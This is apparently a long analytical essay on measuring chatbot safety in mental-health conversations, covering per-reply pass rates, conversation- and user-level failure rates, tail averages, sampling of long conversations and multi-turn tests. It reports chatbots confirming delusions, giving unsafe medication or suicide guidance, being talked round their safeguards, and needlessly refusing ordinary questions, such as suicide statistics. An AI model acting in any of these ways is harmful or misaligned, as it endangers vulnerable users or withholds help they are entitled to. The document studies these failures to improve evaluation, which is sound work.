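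Meta's *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) contains a good argument for this approach. Of the hate speech Meta removed, its software had found more than 97% before anyone reported it, but that figure left out the hate speech Meta failed to remove. Prevalence counts what people actually saw, so Meta called it "the most important metric". Instagram looked fairly safe by that measure. Meta (2022) estimated that only 4 or 5 in every 10,000 views on Instagram in the third quarter of 2022 were of bullying or harassment.

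Arturo Béjar, who led Facebook's work on user safety until 2015, returned as a consultant in 2019 and came to think that prevalence missed most of the harm. He relied on an internal survey from the summer of 2021 that asked Instagram users about bad experiences in the previous seven days. Almost 240,000 people took part, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*. Among those aged 13 to 15, 13% said they had received unwanted sexual advances that week, according to *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023), given to a US Senate subcommittee.

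The survey and the prevalence figures could both be accurate. At 5 violations per 10,000 views, someone who looks at 2,000 posts in a week will see one violation on average, so a tiny share of views can affect a large share of people. Meta's measure also leaves out private messages. According to Meta's internal slides, which became a court exhibit in January 2024, 68.6% of survey respondents who reported unwanted sexual advances said the advances came through direct messages.

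The definition of a violation matters just as much. Carter (2023), in *Former Meta security expert details how executives ignored warnings*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Meta's rules did not clearly prohibit adults from flooding a teenager's posts with kiss emojis. Béjar testified that in half of the experiences teenagers rated as most intense, the content looked harmless to an outsider. Morrin's concern about chatbots is similar, because a grader may pass every reply in a conversation that is harming someone. The Washington Examiner's *Meta whistleblower testifies that executives failed to react to teenage struggles* reports that Béjar accused Meta at the hearing of "grading its own homework".

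Surveys can also overstate harm. Béjar told Meta's leaders that 51% of users had a negative experience every week, but the 22 experiences in the survey included seeing too many ads and having the app crash. Meta's researchers later revised the figure for unwanted advances among the youngest users from 24.4% to 13%. The lower figure is still alarming, but publishing the first one would have made the problem look nearly twice as large.

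Meta spokesman Andy Stone called it "absurd" to suggest that surveys and prevalence conflict, and said Meta acts on both, according to the Wall Street Journal's *His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens* (2023). Meta said in a statement carried by Fortune (2023) that such surveys had led to features like warnings on hurtful comments. This answers the charge that Meta ignored its surveys better than it answers Béjar's complaint about what Meta told the public. He wanted companies to publish, every quarter, the percentage of teenagers who had received unwanted sexual advances. Meta was still reporting prevalence in its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

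Chatbot companies could survey their users too, and would probably learn about distress that graders can't see in transcripts. But someone whom a chatbot has talked into a delusion may not know that something bad has happened, whereas a teenager who receives an unwanted sexual message usually does. Sharma and colleagues found that most users who had acted on false beliefs still held them, and that users rated conversations of this kind more favourably than average, so a satisfaction survey could record some of the worst outcomes as successes.

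## The case for counting conversations and users, and reporting the worst outcomes

If a chatbot talks someone into a delusion over three weeks, a grader may not find any single reply to mark as the failure. Some clinicians therefore want safety tests to assess whole conversations, or to follow the user over time, instead of grading each reply separately.

Morrin compares grading only a chatbot's output to aiming an alcohol programme only at people who are already visibly jaundiced. To judge whether a trainee doctor is safe, medical examiners watch the trainee interview an actor, typically for dozens of turns, and consider the whole interview rather than one scripted line.

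An experiment with simulated teenagers supports this approach. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a study by researchers at Vals AI and Stanford, tested 18 chatbots in 32,555 conversations. The researchers made 983 versions of 106 scenarios by varying how the teenager responded. When the teenager pushed back on the chatbot's answer, failures became 10 to 12 percentage points more common on mental health diagnosis, medication and substance misuse. This happened with more than 80% of the chatbots when they had no added instructions about talking to teenagers. A test that ended with the chatbot's first answer would have missed these extra failures.

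Even a complete transcript can mislead, because, as Morrin notes, psychiatrists' highest-risk patients are sometimes those who say the least. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) also notes that people can move towards a crisis and back within a single conversation, so grading only the last message may miss the moment when someone needed help.

### What the proposals would measure

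Morrin wants testers to run conversations of a fixed length, at least five turns and preferably more, and report what happens at each turn. The report would show when the chatbot first confirmed a delusion, when it first tried to help, and whether it kept trying. An existing test, Psychosis-bench, does some of this over 12 turns. A language model scores how far the chatbot confirms the user's delusion, from 0 for keeping the user grounded in reality to 2 for amplifying the delusion. It scores the chatbot's help with harmful plans in a similar way and counts its safety interventions. Turn-by-turn scores would distinguish a chatbot that started badly and recovered from one that started well and ended by amplifying the delusion, even if both had the same average score.

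Morrin also proposes studying people directly. After a short conversation, participants would say how certain they were of a belief, whether they would consider evidence against it, and how strongly they wanted to keep talking. Researchers could then ask how they slept. For more serious harm, clinicians would report suspected cases, patients could donate their transcripts, and researchers would link these to records of hospital admissions and self-harm. Morrin hopes this would move the debate "from anecdotes to denominators". But clinicians' reports supply only the numerator, the suspected cases, and the number of people who used a chatbot in a similar way without harm would have to come largely from the companies.

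Saltz and Leibowicz wrote their primer for a March 2026 workshop at OpenAI's New York offices, held by Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose partners include AI companies. They distinguish five levels at which a company could look for risk: a single turn, a conversation of several turns, several sessions, a user's whole account, and signals from outside the product. They don't specify which figures a company should publish at each level. The workshop's participants broadly agreed that it isn't enough for companies to measure their own systems against their own rubrics. They wanted benchmarks shared across the industry, and many favoured a trusted third party that could hold sensitive conversations and make them available to researchers. That access would make it easier for outsiders to check a per-user rate, though someone would still have to determine what users had consented to. Partnership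 on AI's follow-up to the workshop, *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today*, still lists "evaluating outcomes that actually matter" among the unsolved challenges.

*REACH-LC* is the proposal that most directly addresses months of use. It is an appendix to an article by Kyomen (2026), in *Humane Intelligence in Geropsychiatric Care*, written for a committee of psychiatrists who specialise in ageing. Evaluators would follow an AI system through several sessions and record each failure by type, with codes such as OMIT and AGREE (apparently for omissions and excessive agreement). They would also report whether the system kept to approved methods, how promptly it escalated when someone needed more help, and whether its relationship with the user remained safe. Kyomen offers these criteria as a starting point for experts to refine through rounds of structured consultation. Pilot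 tests would begin in geriatric psychiatry. The hardest part may be defining a safe relationship precisely enough for two evaluators to reach the same judgement.

Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the mental health company Spring Health, present a ready-to-use test in *VERA-MH*. They evaluate whole conversations partly because a reply that is harmless once may do harm if the chatbot keeps repeating it. A language model plays 100 fictional users: 30 each at high, medium and low risk of suicide, and 10 at no risk. Each user has two conversations with the chatbot, of up to 30 turns each. A second model then judges each conversation using up to 35 questions, starting with those about the most serious failures.

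The judge rates the chatbot on five dimensions: whether it noticed signs of risk, asked about them, guided the user to human help, was supportive, and kept within appropriate limits for an AI. The judge rates each dimension as "best practice", "suboptimal but low potential for harm", "high potential for harm" or "not relevant". The resulting evaluation card has 20 numbers, which show how often the chatbot received each rating on each dimension. A reader might learn that a chatbot nearly always notices risk but often fails to guide people to human help, which a single pass rate would hide. Belli and colleagues put the cost at around $220 per provider, so a company could easily afford to run the test on every release.

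The judge also seems fairly reliable. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians independently used an earlier version of the rubric to rate simulated conversations. Their agreement was 0.77, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the model judge agreed with them about as well. That is stronger agreement than the 71% to 77% among OpenAI's clinicians, because those simple percentages include agreement by chance. However, the clinicians had mixed views on how realistic the simulated users were.

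VERA-MH tests each conversation separately, so it can't track how one person fares across several. The judge is given only the text, without any pop-ups or alerts to human staff. The conversations are also short. In the published runs, each chatbot wrote about 2,100 to 2,600 messages, or roughly 10 to 13 per conversation if there were 200 conversations. So although VERA-MH is ready to use, it leaves out the weeks and months of use that worry clinicians most. *REACH-LC* would cover them but isn't ready.

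### The ethics of averaging

Suppose an update makes a million replies slightly less clumsy but also leads to one person's death. The pass rate goes up. Nearly everyone would think this a terrible trade, but there are two reasons for thinking so, and they have different implications for what companies should report.

One objection to a pass rate is that it gives every failure the same weight, whether the chatbot sounded a little robotic or explained how to die. Even a utilitarian, who adds up everyone's gains and losses, would object to that. A company could answer this objection by giving more serious failures more weight in the average.

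The other is that some harms may be too small to outweigh a death, however many people suffer them. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, imagines a health manager who can either save one young adult's life or spare any number of people a mild headache. He argues that the manager should save the life however many headaches there are, but should let the young adult die if that would prevent enough cases of paraplegia. He cites a survey of 532 people in which about 95% said no number of headaches could outweigh the death, and 64% agreed with him on both cases. Most respondents were philosophy students or subscribers to a philosophy mailing list, so we can learn little about the wider public from it.

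Voorhoeve explains the difference by imagining himself in each person's place. Someone facing paraplegia could reasonably spend their own money on curing themselves rather than saving a stranger's life, but someone facing a headache could not. A smaller harm therefore counts against a death only if the person facing it could reasonably put themselves first. In *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (2014), he called this principle "Aggregate Relevant Claims".

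The philosopher T. M. Scanlon has a similar example, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which we can either let an innocent person suffer electric shocks or interrupt a televised match that millions are enjoying. On Scanlon's view, we have to justify our choice to each person separately, and no viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as that of the person being shocked. Averaging over users fails this test, because it lets slightly better conversations for a million people make up for one person's death, although the person who died gets none of the benefit.

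Derek Parfit raised a serious objection, which *Parfit on aggregation and iteration* (2012) defends. Suppose we can give either one person an extra year of life or everyone in a population of a million an extra minute. If we choose the year a million times, for a different person each time, everyone gains a year. If we choose the minute each time, everyone gains a million minutes, or about 1.9 years. A rule that seems compassionate in one case can therefore leave everybody worse off when we apply it repeatedly. AI companies make such choices with every update. If they always accepted any number of small losses to avoid one grave harm, their chatbot might become too cautious to help anyone who is sad, including some people at risk.

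Reporting only the worst outcome would also be a mistake. With hundreds of millions of users, several companies might each have to report a death, and readers need to know whether there was one or fifty. The number of people who suffer the gravest harms matters even if no number of headaches could outweigh a death. The arguments therefore favour reporting how many people suffered harm at each level of severity, without combining the levels into one score. On Voorhoeve's principle, suicide attempts and psychotic breakdowns would probably count alongside deaths, but stilted replies would not.

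People accept tiny risks of death whenever they cross a road, and a tiny risk from using a chatbot would be just as defensible if every user faced roughly the same risk. But Adam Raine's risk was far higher than the average user's. He had been writing about suicide for months, according to his parents, and OpenAI's software had flagged hundreds of his messages, so the company had information it could have used to recognise his risk.

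### Scores that look at the worst results

OpenAI already uses a strict worst-case rule for deliberate misuse. Its GPT-6 Astra card reports how well the model resists simulated attackers who adapt their approach over several turns. The attacker gets n attempts, and the model succeeds only if it avoids unsafe assistance in all of them. Suppose testers make ten attempts to get each of 100 kinds of harmful help, and the model gives way once on each of five kinds. It has resisted 99.5% of the attempts but scores only 95%. Increasing n can only lower the score or leave it unchanged.

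The rule suits misuse because an attacker needs only one success. The same is true of a suicidal person who keeps asking about methods. The two groups can overlap, since Saltz and Leibowicz cite an essay by a writer who got round a chatbot's safeguards while actively considering suicide. Yet OpenAI scores its simulated mental health conversations by the share of messages that comply. If a single reply contains instructions for suicide, the whole conversation should count as a failure. The rule works less well for emotional dependence, because the harm may come from hundreds of messages that each pass.

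A tail average, known in finance as conditional value at risk, is less drastic. It is the average harm among the worst-affected fraction of cases, such as the worst 5% of conversations. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that an ordinary average is the wrong summary when rare failures can be very severe, and points out that nuclear regulators require several layers of defence and an explicit analysis of uncertainty instead of judging safety by expected outcomes. The comparison is imperfect because one reactor accident can harm thousands of people at once, while chatbots are more likely to harm people one at a time. This should make it easier to learn from early cases if someone is counting them.

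Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, used a tail average as their main safety measure for 11 models. They had three models, including two of the 11, grade the replies to 901 socially sensitive prompts for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliability, then averaged the combined scores of the worst 5%. They say models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail.

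Their overall results don't bear this out. On this test, the tail average added almost nothing to the ordinary average for ranking the models. Both averages put the eleven models in the same order, except that Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swapped places, and those two were close on both the ordinary average (0.46 and 0.45) and the tail average (3.50 and 3.78). Whenever one model's tail average was more than twice another's, its ordinary average was at least 2.8 times as high. The tail average might add much more in a study of users, where harm can build up in a few people over months.

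### Length, trivial lapses and needless refusals

The simplest measure based on conversations or users is the any-failure rate, the share of them with at least one failing reply. Critics can point out that this rate rises with the number of replies even if the chatbot gets no worse, because each reply is another chance to fail. An app whose users talk for hours will look worse than one whose users ask a single question, and a company could improve its rate just by cutting conversations short.

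Testers can deal with much of this by comparing chatbots over conversations of the same length. But setting a maximum length is not enough, because users can leave early. Belli and colleagues told their simulated users to leave if they no longer expected useful answers, and many left in apparent frustration. In the published runs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about a fifth fewer messages than GPT-4o. A chatbot that drives people away has fewer chances to make a mistake, so its failure rate may be misleadingly low.

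Morrin suggests borrowing methods medical researchers use to study the time until an event. For instance, testers could estimate how many turns pass before the first sign of high risk, while allowing for conversations that end early. These estimates can still mislead if people who leave early differ from those who stay, as they probably do.

Adjusting for length can also hide some of the harm. If a chatbot's design keeps a lonely person talking for five hours a day, the product is partly responsible for the extra exposure. Fixed-length tests are best for comparing models, but a report on how users fare should count everything that happened to them over a month, however long they talked.

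Another objection is that an any-failure rate counts a clumsy sentence the same as a dangerous one. If the standard is strict enough, almost every long conversation will contain some lapse, and the rate will no longer distinguish good chatbots from bad ones. Abhishek and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they measured whether a reply was harmful in any way. Ten of the 11 models scored above 0.96 out of 1 on their worst prompts.

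Severity grades are the natural solution. A company could publish the share of conversations with "high potential for harm", as VERA-MH does for each dimension, and list lesser faults separately. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) also considers the user's circumstances. Its graders rate the severity of the potential harm and its likelihood for that user, each from 1 to 7. Advice to take on a large debt gets the highest likelihood rating if the user has no income, though the same advice might be reasonable for someone else.

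To assign grades, someone has to decide where serious harm begins, and a company that grades itself has a reason to set that threshold high. Belli and colleagues admit that their 20 numbers make it harder to compare chatbots, but they worry that a single score would become a target. A grade also measures only the potential for harm. Participants in a workshop reported in Stanford Center for Digital Health's *AI Safety* stressed the need to distinguish harmful outcomes from the mechanisms that cause them. Failing to offer a crisis line is one possible mechanism. To learn how often it leads to self-harm, researchers would need the health records that Morrin wants to link.

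Worst-case scores may reward refusal, which is the objection with the most direct consequences for users. A chatbot that never discusses suicide will never give anyone dangerous instructions, and Abhishek and colleagues acknowledge that low measured risk may reflect refusals rather than safe help. Saltz and Leibowicz describe a 2025 RAND study in which Gemini would not say how many people die by suicide in the United States each year, and ChatGPT would not directly answer a question about the best online resources for someone having suicidal thoughts. In another study they describe, an open-source model became less likely to invite further conversation as users showed more signs of suicide risk.

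A chatbot's refusal to continue a conversation may be dangerous. Morrin notes that patients whose psychotherapy ends prematurely tend to do worse, and that a caller whose crisis call drops unexpectedly may lose help that was working. Morrin says that neither finding proves that a chatbot's refusal harms anyone. Still, both are reasons not to assume that ending a conversation is the safe choice.

Companies can measure needless refusals separately and publish the result beside the safety score. In the Astra card, OpenAI plots how safely each model handles harmful requests against how helpful it is with legitimate ones. It reports that Astra improved on GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 in this trade-off, so its better safety scores did not come simply from refusing more. But the chart covers requests in general, so a reader concerned about suicide would want the same comparison for conversations about suicide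 alone.

VERA-MH tries to do this by marking false alarms and repeated, unnecessary safety questions as suboptimal. Its ten no-risk users should be ideal for catching false alarms, but if the judge finds no risk in a conversation, it marks the dimensions "not relevant" and stops. It may therefore never record that the chatbot treated a no-risk user as suicidal. Belli and colleagues could fix this by grading the no-risk conversations separately and reporting how many contained a false alarm.

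## What a rate per reply implies for a conversation or a user

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.901 on self-harm with simulated users, which means 9.9% of its replies broke OpenAI's policies. The score alone doesn't show how many test conversations contained a bad reply, because that depends on whether the failures fell in a few conversations or in many. But simple arithmetic gives upper and lower bounds.

### The possible range

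Suppose that every conversation contains n replies and that a fraction q of all replies fail. The any-failure rate is lowest if the failures fall in as few conversations as possible. Since a conversation can contain at most n failures, they must reach at least a fraction q of the conversations. The rate is highest if no conversation has two failures before every conversation has one. There are nq failures per conversation on average, so they can reach a fraction nq of the conversations, or all of them if nq is at least 1. In symbols:

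q ≤ any-failure rate ≤ min(1, nq)

If each conversation had 20 replies, a length chosen only for illustration, the any-failure rate for GPT-5.6 Sol could be anywhere from 9.9% to 100%. It would be 9.9% if the model failed on every reply in about one conversation in ten and on none in the rest. It would be 100% if the failures were spread so that every conversation had at least one, with an average of about two.

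Both ends of the range apply to a hard test rather than to ordinary use. Even if every test conversation contained a bad reply, the share of real conversations with one could be tiny.

A model with a higher pass rate can still fail in more conversations. The June model failed on 3.3% of replies, so its any-failure rate over 20 replies could be anything from 3.3% to 66%, which overlaps with the range for GPT-5.6 Sol. The June model would come out worse only if the failures followed an odd pattern, but such reversals do happen. *TAF-MED* (Jamil and Schmitt, 2026) tested eight models on 500 scripted conversations in which someone with a serious illness says they will treat themselves, asks for guidance on medication and follows up twice. Llama 4 Maverick gave unsafe guidance in 74% of its replies and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 68%, but 97% of Gemini's conversations contained unsafe guidance, compared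 with 91% of Llama's, because Gemini's failures were less concentrated.

The upper limit is more useful when failures are very rare. If one reply in 100,000 fails, at most 0.02% of 20-reply conversations can contain a failure, however the failures are distributed. So a per-reply pass rate can support a strong claim about conversations, provided it is extremely high and comes from a representative sample.

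OpenAI could replace the range with an exact figure, because it already grades every reply in these tests. It does something similar for factual errors in the same system card, where it measures both the percentage of claims that are wrong and the percentage of replies that contain at least one wrong claim.

### If failures were independent

People usually get a single figure by assuming that failures are independent, so that each reply has the same chance q of failing whatever happened before. The chance that all n replies pass is then (1 − q)^n, and the any-failure rate is 1 − (1 − q)^n. Over 20 replies, this gives 1 − 0.901^20, or 87.6%, for GPT-5.6 Sol and 48.9% for the June model.

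Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, invert the formula to find how many steps a model can complete without an error. If each step succeeds with probability p, the model has probability s of completing ln(s)/ln(p) steps. At a pass rate of 90.1%, a user has an even chance of meeting a failure within about seven replies. That number rises to about 693 replies at 99.9% and about 6,900 at 99.99%. The last two pass rates would look almost identical on a chart, but a user in a long conversation could easily notice the difference.

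According to his parents' figures, Adam Raine was receiving more than 300 replies a day near the end of his life. A user who receives 300 replies a day for a month has a 99% chance of seeing no failures only if at most about one reply in 900,000 fails.

Sinha and colleagues assume independence only to illustrate the arithmetic, and the *TAF-MED* results show how inaccurate that assumption can be. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe guidance in 20.4% of its first replies, 65.8% of its second and 56.0% of its third. If these failures had been independent, 88.0% of its conversations would have contained at least one, but 74.2% did. For all eight models, the share of conversations with unsafe guidance was 2 to 16 percentage points lower than independence would predict.

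### Why failures cluster

One reason is that some conversations give a chatbot more chances to fail than others. A person in crisis gives it many chances to respond badly about suicide, while a person planning a holiday gives it almost none. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports a related pattern in 142,808 conversations that people had shared publicly from five chatbots. On every platform, conversations with more toxic user messages also had more toxic replies, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.66. Toxic language is a poor proxy for harm, and people choose which conversations to share, but the result is hard to explain if failures are spread randomly across conversations.

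The beta-binomial model is a standard way to describe this. Each conversation has its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1. Within a conversation, replies fail independently at that rate.

The curve has two parameters, α and β. The average failure rate is q = α/(α + β), and the correlation between two replies in the same conversation is ρ = 1/(α + β + 1). If ρ is 0, failures are independent. If it is 1, each conversation either passes or fails on every reply. To find the chance that a conversation has no failures, we multiply the chances that each successive reply passes, given that all the earlier ones did:

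β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + n − 1)/(α + β + n − 1)

Each factor is larger than the one before, because every good reply is evidence that this is one of the safer conversations.

With q at 9.9% and 20 replies, the any-failure rate falls quickly as the correlation rises:

| Correlation between replies | Conversations with at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 0 | 87.6% |
| 0.1 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 31% |
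| 1 | 9.9% |

GPT-5.4's results on *TAF-MED* correspond to a correlation of about 0.3, if we ignore the differences between its first, second and third replies. That much clustering would reduce the 87.6% to about 45%. We can't infer the true correlation in OpenAI's tests from three-turn conversations about medication, but these results suggest that the independence formula could be off by a factor of two.

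Failures can also cluster because a model's earlier mistakes become part of the text it is continuing. Sinha and colleagues tested this by giving models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then supplying one word per turn and asking for a running total. To separate the effect of past errors from that of length, they rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong. The more errors they put in, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Larger models were also affected, but "thinking" models, which reason before they answer, were largely immune.

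Keeping a running total is very different from talking to someone who is suicidal. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) summarises earlier research as showing that models do not recover after taking a wrong turn in a conversation. That is too sweeping for safety failures, because in *TAF-MED* about one in five of the conversations that were unsafe at the second reply were safe again at the third. These conversations still count towards the any-failure rate because the user had already received the unsafe guidance.

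The two causes can produce the same pattern. In an urn model, red balls stand for failures and black balls for acceptable replies. After each draw, we return the ball and add another of the same colour, so every failure makes the next one more likely. The number of red balls drawn follows the same beta-binomial distribution as before, even though every conversation starts out equally hard.

A company that finds its failures bunched together therefore can't tell from the counts whether some users are harder to answer well or the model is repeating its own mistakes. If the users differ, the company needs to improve how the model handles certain subjects. If the model is repeating its mistakes, the company might do better to interrupt the conversation or start a fresh one. Testers could check using the method of Sinha and colleagues, which is to replace the bad replies in the history with good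 ones and see whether the next reply improves.

### The same failures among 100,000 users

The same arithmetic applies to users, who may each receive hundreds of replies across many conversations. Suppose 100,000 users receive 100 replies each, and 10,000 of the 10 million replies fail. The pass rate is 99.9%. If the failures are spread at random, about 9,500 users (9.5%) receive at least one. If every failure goes to the same 100 users, for whom every reply fails, only 0.1% of users are affected.

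Comparing the two services by the share of users with any failure would make the concentrated one look almost 100 times safer. For some harms that would be right. If a single reply with instructions for suicide can lead to a death, it is far worse for 9,500 people to receive one than for 100 people to receive many. But if the harm comes from repetition, as when a chatbot keeps confirming a delusion, this comparison makes the more dangerous service look safer, because one bad reply may do little harm while 100 in a row could be disastrous.

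A tail average can distinguish the two cases. We can average the number of failures met by the worst-affected 0.1% of users, which here is 100 people. In the concentrated case, they met 100 failures each. In the random case, about 15 of them would have met three failures and nearly all the rest two, for an average of about 2.2.

| | Failures fall at random | Failures fall on 100 users |
|---|---|---|
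| Pass rate per reply | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Users with at least one failure | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| Average failures, worst 0.1% of users | 2.2 | 100 |
| Average failures, worst 1% of users | 1.5 | 10 |
| Average failures, worst 10% of users | 1 | 1 |

At 10%, the tail average no longer distinguishes the two cases. The worst-affected 10,000 users include everyone who met a failure, so the average in both cases is 10,000 failures divided by 10,000 people. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) gives the general rule that if the tail is wide enough to contain every case with a failure, the tail average changes only when the ordinary average does.

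The width of the tail therefore matters a great deal. Abhishek and colleagues averaged the worst 5% of prompts. In the concentrated case here, averaging the worst 5% of users would give two failures each, because the 100 people who encountered all the failures would be only a fiftieth of that group. Companies could publish tail averages at several widths, or simply the number of users who encountered one failure, two to five, and so on. All of these figures are harder to estimate from a sample than to calculate from complete records.

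Ties also complicate the average for the worst 0.1%. In the random case, about 460 people encountered at least two failures, so the 100 worst-affected users include only some of those with exactly two. An average over everyone with two or more would no longer describe the worst 0.1%. Acerbi and Tasche (2001) avoid this in *Expected Shortfall* by keeping the size of the group fixed.

They proposed the measure to replace value at risk, which was then the standard at banks. Value at risk is the smallest loss among the worst A% of outcomes, so it doesn't change when the other losses in that group are larger. Suppose the hundredth-worst-affected user met two failures on each of two services, but the ten worst-affected users met three each on one service and 100 each on the other. The services would look equally safe in a report that gave only the hundredth user's two failures.

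A safety score kept separate from other scores can still obscure rare, serious violations. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) leaves safety out of its overall reliability score on the grounds that averaging would obscure violations, which it describes as a "tail phenomenon". But its separate safety score is based on the probability of a violation multiplied by the expected severity, so a frequent, mild violation and a rare, grave one can get the same score.

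Grading errors can distort the any-failure rate more than the pass rate. Suppose a chatbot never fails, but the grader wrongly rejects one good reply in 1,000. The measured pass rate would be 99.9%, close to the true 100%, but 9.5% of users with 100 replies would appear to have had at least one failure, as in the random case above. A tail average for the worst-affected 0.1% would help rule out the concentrated case, since random grading errors would rarely fall on the same person many times. It couldn't show whether the scattered failures were real, so someone would have to check the rejected replies.

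### Evidence of clustering among ChatGPT's users

Signs of distress appear to cluster among ChatGPT's real users. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that 700 million people were sending 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, or about 26 each. OpenAI saw possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.01% of messages. If those messages were scattered at random, they would come from about 0.26% of users each week. OpenAI estimated that they came from 0.07%, which implies that each affected user sent nearly four such messages a week on average.

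Because OpenAI rounded its figures, the true average could be anywhere from just under two to about six. The two sources also describe different months. But rounding can't explain why fewer users were affected than a random scatter would produce.

These are signs of distress rather than failures, but ChatGPT can only mishandle a delusion if the user has one, so these failures probably cluster too. If we started from the failure rate per message and assumed that failures were independent, we would therefore overestimate how many people experience one and underestimate how many each of those people experiences.

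### Long conversations in a random sample

So far every conversation, or every user, has had the same number of replies, but real conversations vary widely in length. Suppose that 1% of conversations have 500 turns and the rest have five. In every 100 conversations, the long one contains 500 turns and the other 99 contain 495 between them. Long conversations then account for about half of all turns but only about 1% of a random sample of conversations.

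The lower limit on the any-failure rate also no longer holds when conversations differ in length, because it depended on every conversation having the same number of replies. With this mixture, 9.9% of all replies could fail even if only 0.2% of conversations contained a failure.

Such a mixture of conversation lengths is plausible. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) describes 531,044 conversations from a single day in October 2022 on Chai, an app for chatting with AI characters. Half had ten or fewer messages, but 1.2% had more than 500 and 0.1% had more than 5,000. So in every 1,000 conversations, the 12 longest contained more than 10,000 messages in total, over twice as many as the 500 shortest combined. *PIPPA* (2023) covers conversations from a rival app, Character.AI, which had a median of 10 turns and a mean of 40. The longest had 11,491.

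ChatGPT is mostly a different kind of product, and the conversations Yan and colleagues collected were much shorter, with a median of two turns. But users had shared these conversations publicly, and people may be unlikely to share one they have continued every night for months, so the sample may underrepresent long conversations.

The measured failure rate depends on how testers sample replies as well as how they grade them. Chatterji and colleagues drew about 1.1 million conversations at random and took one message from each. That suited their aim of describing what people use ChatGPT for, but a safety team that used the same method on the mixture above would underestimate the failure rate. If 2% of replies failed in long conversations and 0.1% in short ones, the rate across all replies would be 1.05%. The team would estimate 0.12%, because only one in 100 of its sampled replies would come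 from a long conversation. Weighting each reply by the length of its conversation would correct this, but the team would still have few replies from long conversations.

Sampling by user has a similar drawback. Chatterji and colleagues also made a sample with up to six messages per person. That may be enough for someone who sends 26 a week, but it would reveal very little about someone who sends hundreds a day. They also excluded deleted conversations, banned accounts, people who had opted out of training on their messages, and anyone who gave an age under 18. These protections are sensible in a study of ordinary use, but a safety audit that copied them would miss many of the people most important to include.

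Researchers sometimes exclude long conversations from their analysis. *Early ChatGPT User Portrait through the Lens of Data* (2023) started with 87,957 shared conversations and removed 8,412 because a common statistical rule classed their lengths as outliers. The Chai researchers counted only conversations of up to 100 messages when they calculated average length, because a few very long ones would have kept the average from stabilizing. Both choices make a typical conversation easier to describe, but they remove the evidence most relevant to harm that builds up over weeks.

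Testers can get round this with length-weighted sampling, which selects each conversation with a probability proportional to its number of turns. For example, they can pick a turn at random from the whole service and read the entire conversation around it. In the mixture above, about 500 of every 1,000 conversations they read would be long, instead of 10, so they could report failures in long conversations with much more confidence. To estimate the any-failure rate for all conversations, they would weight each sampled conversation by one divided by its length, to correct for oversampling long ones.

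### What each measure can and cannot show

These measures all treat one failure like another unless the company also grades severity.

| Measure | What readers can learn | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate per reply | How often a reply is acceptable, and how models compare on the same cases | How many conversations or people the failures reach |
| Any-failure rate per conversation | How many conversations contain a failure | How many failures each contains, and whether one person had several of the affected conversations |
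| Any-failure rate per user | How many people meet a failure | Repeated failures for the same person, since concentrating them lowers the rate |
| Tail average per user | How many failures the worst-affected people meet | How many other people meet a few failures, and the concentration itself if the tail is too wide |

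## Whether safety declines as conversations grow longer

The independence formula and the beta-binomial model both assume that a chatbot's hundredth reply is, on average, as likely to fail as its first. OpenAI said in August 2025 that safeguards may weaken during a long conversation. If they do, a failure rate from a short test will underestimate the rate for the people who have the longest conversations.

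Researchers have looked for a decline in safety as conversations grow longer, using scripted questions, simulated patients and the chat logs of people who became delusional. Most found more failures later in conversations. But failures can become more common for reasons other than weakening safeguards, and only a few of the experiments rule these out.

### Conversations of up to 20 turns

TAF-MED, Jamil and Schmitt's medication test, is the easiest to interpret because every model received the same three messages. In the first, the user asks what to take for a condition they plan to treat themselves, such as a dental abscess. In the next two, the user seeks the same guidance in another way, for instance as a general question about what doctors prescribe.

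Across 4,000 conversations, the eight models gave unsafe guidance in 26.4% of first replies, 63.0% of second replies and 53.1% of third replies. At least one reply was unsafe in 71.6% of conversations. Of the 2,915 conversations that began with a fully safe reply, 61.4% later became unsafe. This share was lowest for Grok 4.3 (24.4%) and highest for Gemini 2.5 Pro (96.2%). Gemini gave unsafe first replies less often than GPT-5.4 Mini (25.8% against 33.8%), so a test of first replies alone would have made Gemini look safer.

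These rates may be slightly low. When two physicians graded 400 of the conversations, they found unsafe guidance in 70.5% of them, while the automated grader found it in 66.0%.

Safety improved between the second and third replies, which doesn't fit a steady decline with length. The kind of follow-up also seemed to matter a great deal. After a safe first reply, the models gave unsafe guidance 75.5% of the time when the user next asked an educational question, but 21.5% of the time when the user asked about getting the drug from a pharmacy.

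Other tests use simulated users. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play 30 kinds of user, each with one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) and one of six aims, such as getting permission to do something risky. Each user talked to each of nine chatbots three times, which gave 810 conversations of at most ten turns, with a median of eight. Another model scored every turn from 1 to 10 for concerning behaviour.

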